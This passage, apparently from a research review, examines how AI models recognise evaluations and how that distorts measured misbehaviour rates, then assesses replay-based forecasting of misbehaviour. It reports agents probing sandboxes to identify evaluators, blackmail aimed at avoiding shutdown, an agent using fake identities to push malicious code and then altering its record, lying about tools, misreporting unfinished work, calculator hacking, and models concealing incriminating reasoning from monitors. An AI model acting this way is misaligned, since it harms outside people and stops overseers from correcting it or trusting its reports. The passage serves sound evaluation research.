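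Agents can also search for clues. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an experiment in which researchers put an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox and told it to find out how and why they had deployed it. The agent found the institute's name in the network settings and inferred an employee's full name from a username. It also reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research from a list of over a thousand model names, and concluded that it was in an evaluation. The researchers tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept recovering the same information by other routes. Removing every detail may not help either, because an empty environment is also a clue. Because the researchers told the agent to investigate, the experiment does not show how often agents notice such clues during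 ordinary work.

How often a model recognizes a test can differ widely from how often it says so in its reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Mythos 5 through simulated cybersecurity exercises that were really tests of whether it would stay within its limits. The model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified the purpose in 45% of its answers. The question may have prompted the suspicion, so the rate at which the model recognized the test unprompted could lie anywhere between those figures, or even outside them.

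### The blackmail comparison

The best-known evidence linking test recognition to behavior comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a study for Anthropic by Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues. They gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's email, where it could learn that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. In one version, they told the model to consider first whether the scenario was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that the scenario was a test.

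This is more than an eightfold difference, but the researchers did not assign the runs to groups; what the model wrote in each run determined its group. A cautious line of reasoning might have led the model both to suspect a test and to avoid blackmail, in which case recognizing the test caused only part of the difference.

Agents also use coercion outside tests. Anthropic cites a 2026 case in which a software maintainer rejected an autonomous agent's code and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A low rate of coercion in a sandbox would therefore be falsely reassuring if the model coerced less only because it recognized the sandbox.

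### What recognition does to a measured rate

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognizes the test and how much its behavior then changes. Let a be the share of runs that the model recognizes as tests, r1 the rate of the behavior in those runs, and r0 the rate in the others. Then:

measured rate = a·r1 + (1 − a)·r0

The blackmail rate was 6.5% when the model recognized the test (r1) and 55.1% when it didn't (r0). If the model recognizes the test in 80% of runs, the measured rate is 0.8 × 6.5% + 0.2 × 55.1%, or about 16%. If it recognizes the test in only 5% of runs, the measured rate is about 53%. A developer who saw the rate fall from 53% to 16% between two versions might credit better training when the new version had only become better at recognizing tests.

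In deployment, a should be close to zero. It isn't exactly zero, because models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation, as they did in 0.76% of OpenAI's internal traffic according to a figure that Järviniemi and colleagues cite. The rate that matters for release is therefore close to r0, and rearranging the formula gives an estimate of it:

r0 = (measured rate − a·r1) ÷ (1 − a)

With a measured rate of 16.2% and a set to 80%, the calculation recovers an r0 of 55%. But if the true share is 70%, r0 is 39%, and if it is 85%, r0 is 71%. The more often the model recognizes the test, the more a small error in a matters, and the fewer runs are left to estimate r0 from. At 80%, a test of 100 runs would leave only 20 in which the model didn't recognize the test. If 11 of those ended in blackmail, the 95% interval would run from about 32% to 77%.

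The correction is too small if the model recognizes tests without saying so. Suppose the model recognizes that it is being tested in 80% of runs but mentions this in only half of those. An evaluator who relies on its reasoning would group the other half with the runs the model didn't recognize as tests. The rate in that combined group would be about 23%, and the evaluator would report this as r0, although the true value is 55%.

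The correction also fails if the model recognizes some kinds of run more readily than others. Suppose half of the coding agent's test tasks contain an obvious temptation to delete something and half contain a subtle one. If the agent never suspected a test, it would take a destructive action in 20% of the obvious tasks and 2% of the subtle ones, or 11% overall. Suppose also that it recognizes 90% of the obvious tasks as tests but only 10% of the subtle ones. The unrecognized runs are then mostly subtle tasks, and the agent takes a destructive action in only 3.8% of them, about a third of the true rate.

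Evaluators can avoid that error by comparing runs of the same task in which the model does and doesn't recognize the test. But the model's reasoning varies from run to run, and the runs in which it becomes suspicious may be those in which it was already being careful. To rule that out, researchers need an experiment in which they control whether the model recognizes the test in each run.

### Switching recognition on and off

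The easiest intervention is to tell the model that the situation is real or that it is a test. But the model may not believe this, and an unusual assurance that everything is real can look like part of a test. Researchers have therefore also intervened on the model's reasoning and internal activity.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues took the first approach in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They studied covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found causal evidence that being aware of an evaluation made OpenAI's models take fewer covert actions, and being unaware made them take more. This supports the view that recognizing a test explains at least part of differences like the one in the blackmail study.

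The second approach, called steering, adds or subtracts a pattern in the model's internal activity that researchers associate with recognizing a test. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda tried it on a model they had trained to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. Steering made the model act as if deployed even when the prompt contained a clue that it was in a test. Because the researchers had trained in the behavior, they knew what the model would do in deployment, which is a much easier case than an unknown tendency to behave well under observation. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic also used steering to suppress the model's internal signs of recognizing a test, and some kinds of misaligned behavior increased.

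Steering can disturb a model's judgment in general, so an increase of that kind does not prove that the model had been hiding something. A fair experiment therefore includes a control group steered with an equally strong but unrelated pattern. If the company with the coding agent had access to the model's internals, it could divide its runs at random between the two patterns and compare the rates of destructive actions without needing to know a. Like the timeout test, this would need about 12,000 runs in each group because the behavior is so rare.

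Developers have recently reported more about how often models recognize tests than about how recognition changes their behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card, or published safety report, for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity and looked for cases in which the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape "a substantive choice". It found such cases in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

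This measure does more than count mentions, because it requires a connection with something the model did. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change. A model that stops to point out a suspected test and a model that behaves better because of one could both count toward the 43%. Readers can't use the figure to correct the audit results without knowing how often the model misbehaves in the same audits when recognition is suppressed.

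Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. In UK AISI's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously attempted to sabotage safety research, but the institute could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

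In those examples, recognizing the test makes a model look safer than it is. It can also do the opposite, because an agent that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. An incident in July 2026 seemed at first to be an example.

On July 28, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* traces the traffic to an exercise in which agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. It had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's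 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the change. When someone challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence that the attempt caused harm.

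Mistakes in the setup contributed. Nobody had told the agent to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led it to conclude that the exercise had no solution within its limits. But it also acted this way in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it really believed they were, the attack would be weaker evidence about deployments in which an agent knows people are real. The institute initially described the evidence as mixed. It published a fuller investigation in October, on the same day that Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

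### What changed in the replays and what did not

Agents on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses, so the replays could not affect anyone. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

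With about four of the clarifications in place, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section stating that the people were real and out of scope and that the agent must not attack them. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against the simplest explanation, that the agent attacked because it believed the people were simulated. In the mixture formula, the edits sharply reduced *a*, at least as measured by the model's answers, while the measured rate stayed the same, as it would if *r1* and *r0* were about equal in this situation. The explicit ban had a large effect, but it combined an instruction with a statement about reality, so we can't tell which one the model responded to.

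The replays are a limited test of this explanation. They began after the agent had spent a long time preparing the attack, so they cannot show whether a mistaken belief led it to start. The researchers chose this run because it was the worst, and continuing in 25 of 25 replays does not mean that the model would start such an attack in most exercises. The model's answer to a direct question may also not reflect what it assumes while working. The replays were also simulations, though only 9% of them included reasoning by Mythos 5 about whether the tool responses were simulated.

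Järviniemi and colleagues propose that Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often argued that the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. The model became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as an attack went on. Yet another AI model reviewed what the agent had seen in those 25 runs and judged that the evidence pointed towards a real maintainer in 18 and was neutral in six.

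If that is right, a model's statements that it recognizes a test result partly from the behavior that evaluators are trying to explain, and sorting runs by those statements will mislead them. In the blackmail study, the model misbehaved less when it said the scenario was a test. Mythos 5, by contrast, often said the people were simulated when it carried out the attack. These are also different beliefs, since a model can think that nobody will be hurt without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct.

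In September 2026, Anthropic published a fuller assessment of the incidents it had disclosed in July from its own cybersecurity tests. It had first attributed them mainly to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. In the new assessment, it said it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's own statements.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model had uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with clearer signs that the environment was real. The clearer signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw individual tool responses without the preceding context were much more likely to conclude that the responses came from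 a real system.

Other models in the same assessment responded differently, so the Mythos 5 results can't be assumed to hold for AI agents generally. An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real, but it continued in most replays. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Its important misunderstanding was about permission, and a sandbox that tested only whether it could recognize a real target would not have revealed it.

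### Whether newer models improved or recognized the test

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises to find out how widespread the behavior was. In each exercise, the agent had a specified target and could try to reach it by attacking uninvolved outsiders. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not completing an attack | Runs in which it stated that tool responses were fabricated |
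|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers | Under 10% |

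The two 0% rates mean different things. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to fail, so its rate might rise in an easier setting. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because it nearly always stated that the responses it received were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

Before release, Anthropic had rated Mythos 5's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's, but here Mythos 5 attempted delivery more than seven times as often. Part of that difference may be an artifact, because Opus 4.8 reached its length limit in 153 of 200 runs. The earlier tests could have missed the problem even if the model never recognized a test. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested an exercise that mixed signals of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

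The later Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that someone was testing their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree on this point. In its September assessment, Anthropic suggested that changes in training had reduced biased reasoning, and found that more alignment training lowered the rate on a separate test. This is evidence that the models' reasoning really changed, but it does not show how much of the fall in attacks resulted from that change.

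Anthropic's replica of the earlier Mythos 5 incident gave higher rates. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The two newer models were willing only after stating that their environment was simulated, which it was. Their rate in real use could therefore be lower than 30%. The institute's figures of 1% and 0.3%, however, could be too low because the models suspected that their conduct was being tested.

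A single figure for evaluation awareness hides these opposing effects. Suppose an agent dismisses 30% of runs as mere simulations, suspects a test of its conduct in another 30%, and does neither in the remaining 40%. If it attacks in 60%, 5% and 30% of these runs respectively, the measured attack rate is 31.5%, close to the 30% that would apply in deployment. Now suppose the next version behaves identically in each situation but dismisses only 10% of runs as simulations and suspects a test in 70%. The measured rate falls to 15.5%, although the deployment rate is still 30%.

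## Forecasting rates of misbehavior and checking them after release

Building a test from real conversations removes many of the cues that would reveal it as a test and presents tasks in roughly the proportions of real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They replayed users' conversations with an existing model, substituting the model due to replace it. They then forecast how often the new model would misbehave and compared these forecasts with its behavior after release. They report the failures in as much detail as the successes, so other developers can use the study as a template for validating their own sandboxes.

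### Replaying conversations with an unreleased model

The method has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after a message from the user and keep everything up to that point, which is called the prefix.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live service.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has been tracking.
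4. Fix the list of misbehaviors and the grader's instructions for each. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Suppose a user asked the old model for a train fare, received a wrong figure and complained. Evaluators give the new model the conversation, ending with the complaint, and it writes its own reply. They don't have to simulate the user, because a real person wrote the user's messages. However, they see only one reply, so they cannot observe how the user and the new model would adapt to each other. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

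The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehavior for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using conversations with each model's predecessor. Eleven categories concern harmful content or the handling of vulnerable users, such as harassment or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished incomplete work. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies.

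### Two measures and two baselines

Directional accuracy is the share of behaviors for which the forecast correctly predicts whether the rate will rise or fall. It ignores the size of the change, so a forecast that harassment will rise by 10% counts as correct even if harassment triples.

The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the real rate using the symmetric multiplicative error, max(r1/r2, r2/r1), where r1 is the forecast and r2 is the real rate. If the real rate is 20 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an error of 2×, and a perfect forecast has an error of 1×. Ratios suit rare behavior better than differences do, because forecasting 2 per 100,000 when the real rate is 40 is a more serious error than forecasting 250 when it is 300, even though the difference is smaller. The ratio is useless if either rate is zero, so the researchers added half an event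 to each count. A count of zero events in 100,000 replies therefore became 0.5.

A forecast is worth the effort only if it is more accurate than forecasts that take less work. The simplest is the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did. The second baseline came from OpenAI's existing Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave and cover nine of the content categories. The researchers turned scores on these tests into rates by fitting a line for each category through the scores and real rates of three earlier models.

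### What the forecasts got right and wrong

The nine categories and three releases give 27 changes in real rates, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes (92%), while the Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes that large.

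The whole difference between 12 and 7 comes from two categories. Every model had a failure rate of zero on the Challenging Prompts about extremism, so this baseline predicted no change at any of the three releases and missed all three. The other two misses were on help with violent wrongdoing. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than guessing. The simulation's advantage on extremism is still useful, because a large sample of ordinary traffic can sometimes detect a behavior that occurs a few times per 100,000 replies, while a test that every model passes cannot show which way a rate is moving.

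The forecast rates were typically close to the real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the study, reports a median error of 1.5×. Over all 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares ratios instead of differences. But much of that correlation arises because some behaviors are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000, so forecasts based only on which behaviors had been common before would also have correlated well with them. On the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for the previous-rate baseline.

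Individual behaviors show more clearly what the simulation added. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of the forecast | Error of the previous rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Stating in its reasoning that it is in a test | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.2× | 4.7× |
| Misrepresenting work as complete | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1× | 1.0× |
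| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The method did best on lying about tools (first row). The rate more than tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The method did worst on calculator hacking (last row), in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had carried out a search. The simulation predicted that this behavior would almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

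The simulation did not beat the baseline assumption that nothing would change. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviors. The main test scored each forecast by the probability it had given to the number of cases researchers later counted, and the simulation's average score was no better than the baseline's (p = 0.66). Three behaviors in the table largely decided that result, because the simulation's gain on lying about tools did not make up for its losses on fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

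Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation won on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, and on only 3 of the other 9. Developers most want to predict large changes, but before release they do not know which behaviors will change. The split also favors the simulation by construction, because a baseline that predicts no change must be wrong by at least 1.5× in the first group and by less than that in the second.

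The simulation did better against the Challenging Prompts, with more accurate rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). That result is weaker than it looks because the analysis changed. Williams and colleagues record in an appendix that they registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They could not have fitted the new forecasts to those rates, but they registered them after the release they were supposed to predict.

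After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in its own analysis. One had made the Challenging Prompts look less accurate than they were. The other was a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the previous-rate baseline look worse. Correcting them hurt the simulation in both comparisons:

| Version of the analysis | Against the previous rate | Against the Challenging Prompts |
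|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | Better on 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better on 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing outcomes | 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

The only forecasts made before release therefore did not significantly beat either baseline. Registration let the researchers publish this history and let readers check it. The method would have looked considerably stronger if the researchers had reported only the April analysis.

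The study also tested the third step, the search for untracked misbehavior. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated conversations would have found it before that release. This was only one success, though, found in hindsight and for a fairly common behavior. For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and their audit of real conversations found none. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the audit would detect any new behavior that appears at least ten times in the sample.

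### Where the errors came from

Such a forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live service, or because people use the new model differently from the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own users instead of from GPT-5.2's users.

If the second simulation's rate differs from the real rate, the difference comes from the environment, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same. The two simulations share a model and an environment, so if their rates differ, the conversations must have changed. Suppose the forecast for some behavior is 15 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 10, and the real rate is 20. The environment error is 2× and the error from changed usage is 1.5×, but they partly cancel, so the forecast is off by only 1.33×.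 A forecast can therefore be close to the real rate despite two substantial errors, which may not cancel next time.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the live service. They have since corrected this. Tools are a harder problem because a web search repeated a month later returns different pages.

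A developer can measure the environment error before release by having the current model continue its own conversations and comparing the result with its known rate. GPT-5.2's harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000 in simulation and 56.0 in deployment. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 by the same proportion gives about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse. The correction works only if the environment distorts both models' behavior equally.

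Developers cannot measure in advance how usage will change. Such changes mattered less here, but the study covered only four successive versions of one chat service, released within about seven months. If a new model could control users' computers, people would make requests that appear in none of the old conversations, and the replay would miss any misbehavior those requests led to. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the forecasts would stay accurate after such a step change in what a model can do.

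Usage also shifts while a model is deployed. The typical behavior's rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although updates to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. The researchers had sampled conversations over a long period to cover more kinds of use, but they now think the most recent ones might have given better forecasts.

### The same grader on both sides

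The same grader scored the simulated and the real replies, so its mistakes could make the two rates agree. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would add about 10 per 100,000 to both rates, and several of GPT-5.4's rates in real replies were close to that. OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but the study does not correct the rates for grader errors.

This is a known concern for fabricated facts. In its report on a later model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI notes that the grader for this category has lower precision, meaning more of its flags are false alarms. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds that removing personal details from conversations may create false positives and may affect two models differently. If the software replaces a name or date with a placeholder, a reply that relies on the original detail may look invented.

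Some graders also need to read the model's reasoning. For example, a reply counts as a fabricated fact only if the reasoning indicates that the model did not believe it. If future models reveal less in their reasoning, the flagged rate will fall in both the simulation and the live service, and the two rates will still agree.

OpenAI designed the method, ran it on its own models and checked it against logs that outsiders cannot see. It excluded business accounts, API use, its coding agent, temporary chats and any conversation with an attached file. The results therefore cover only one company's consumer chat service, and the excluded uses probably include many where a model can do the most damage.

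### Recognition rates and simulated tools

The replayed conversations gave the model few signs that it was in a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of runs from six groups of conventional tests. Rates of stated awareness of being tested and of reasoning about oversight were also far closer to those in real use in the replays than in conventional alignment tests. If a model suspects a test equally often in the sandbox and in deployment, and reacts to the suspicion in the same way, the measured rate of misbehavior doesn't need to be corrected for the model recognizing tests.

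The classifier relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions. Most of its false alarms on real conversations involved people doing schoolwork or informally trying out the model. The simulated transcripts in this experiment came from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations, so the experiment did not show whether a new model would detect that a different model had written the earlier replies.

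Agents are much harder to replay than chats. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task, and each call can depend on files or services that have changed since. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tools, as in ToolEmu, to keep the unreleased agent off the live systems. They tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent, choosing only those for which they could recover the full state of the code.

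They gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it can return the same result when the new agent makes the same call, and can reproduce faults such as a dropped connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can execute commands
- a database of past tool calls and their responses
- read-only access to network services

Another model judged realism. It was shown the shared beginning of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the added help and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell the endings apart.

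That score measures only how real the endings looked to one judge, built on GPT-5.4. A second check provides better evidence. GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools and misbehaved at rates close to those in the real traffic. OpenAI describes the simulated rates as just about within the error bars.

The company with the coding agent could use the same approach. It could first have the earlier version repeat its logged tasks with simulated tools and check whether the simulation reproduces the logged rate of 0.45%. It could then run the new version from the same starting points. The resulting forecast would have to predict the new version's real rate better than assuming the rate will stay at 0.45%.

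### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators do not have the logs, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehavior. They were right 63.9% of the time, while guessing would be right 50% of the time.

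*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories. Predicted and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Predictions this accurate can distinguish common failures from rare ones, but they can't show whether a rate is below a limit unless it is far below. Messages from WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although that behavior did not exist when the volunteers wrote them.

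About two-thirds of the public conversations sampled had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Predictions were much worse for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, such as promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in these categories about 37 times those in the others, but they also report an average error of 3.6× across the eight misalignment categories, which include these six. The two figures cannot be on the same scale, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

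Outsiders usually cannot read a model's reasoning either. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from 3.6× to 4.0×. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. A grader given only a confident answer has little evidence that the model was uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four developers. They gave each model 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag any reply it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. But neither ranking was checked against the other developers' real traffic. An OpenAI model was also grading OpenAI models, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to marking its own homework. Repeating the grading with a different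 judge barely changed the order, but that judge was also from OpenAI.

### Later forecasts

OpenAI still uses the method, but its later reports show how easily a developer can lose the ability to check a forecast. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it published estimated rates of misbehavior, including harassment in about 0.056% of replies. It called the method "still experimental" and warned of sometimes significant biases. The estimates covered the model alone, without the other safeguards that block some replies in real use. OpenAI therefore expected lower rates in real use, and a fair check would have to measure the model's output before those safeguards act.

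OpenAI did not carry out that check as planned. When it released GPT-5.6, it said it had changed the simulation too much to fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real rates. Improving the simulation was sensible, but a developer can do that and still keep the old grader and measurement software to score the old forecast. Otherwise, each forecast may become impossible to check just as the data arrive.

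OpenAI measured the environment error again by having GPT-5.5 continue its own conversations, and found a median of 1.5×. It then forecast changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the new series, by comparing simulations of the two models, so that distortions common to both could cancel. It predicted about 10% less concealed uncertainty and about 30% less misrepresentation of unfinished work. These changes are smaller than the typical environment error, so the forecasts depend heavily on that cancellation. OpenAI also used a lenient significance test and did not correct for the number of categories, so about one category in ten would appear to change by chance alone.

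A forecast about coding agents fared better. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring. When OpenAI's employees began using the model, the company monitored it and found increases "of similar magnitude". OpenAI gives no figures for this comparison in the text of its report. The simulation had also drawn partly on conversations with a near-final version of the same model, so changes in how people used it were less of a problem.

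For the next major model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a 53% reduction that is too large to attribute to chance. But searches for credentials, such as stored passwords and access keys, became more common.

Test recognition was a greater problem in this simulation than in the chat study. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mixture of models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models. OpenAI considers the judge's comparison of real and simulated endings more informative. The judge picked the simulated ending over the real one 42.6% of the time, down from 49.5% in the original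 study, but this judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, was more capable than the original one.

GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning showed awareness of a test, so awareness stated in the reasoning does not explain the improvement. Some of the improvement might come from GPT-6 Astra revealing less, because the monitor judged misbehavior by reading the models' reasoning, and the same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI could test this by having people compare the two models' actions on a sample of the tasks without seeing the reasoning.

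## Checking whether passes and rankings hold outside the sandbox

A forecast failure rate can be accurate even if the sandbox is wrong about which cases fail, because its errors can cancel out. But developers also use sandboxes to approve particular tasks and to choose between agents. For these uses, they need to know whether a sandbox pass will hold in deployment and whether the best agent in the sandbox will also be the best there.

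### Agreement and false clearance

Zhan and colleagues compared simulated smart-home trials with physical ones. They define two measures for matched cases, which evaluators run in both settings. Verdict fidelity is the share of matched cases in which the verdict is the same in both settings. False clearance risk is the share of sandbox passes that fail in the real setting.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 invented cases in both settings:

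| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in the sandbox | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Fails in the sandbox | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The verdicts inside and outside the sandbox agree in 895 of 1,000 cases, so verdict fidelity is 89.5%. Of the 900 cases that pass in the sandbox, 45 fail outside it, so the false clearance risk is 5%.

Suppose the company replaces the sandbox with a judge that passes everything. The judge's verdicts match the real outcome in 915 cases, or 91.5%, so by that measure it beats the sandbox. But its false clearance risk is 8.5%, and it catches none of the 85 real failures, while the sandbox catches 40. The judge scores well on agreement only because failures are rare. If an agent failed in 0.2% of real tasks, a judge that passed everything would be right 99.8% of the time.

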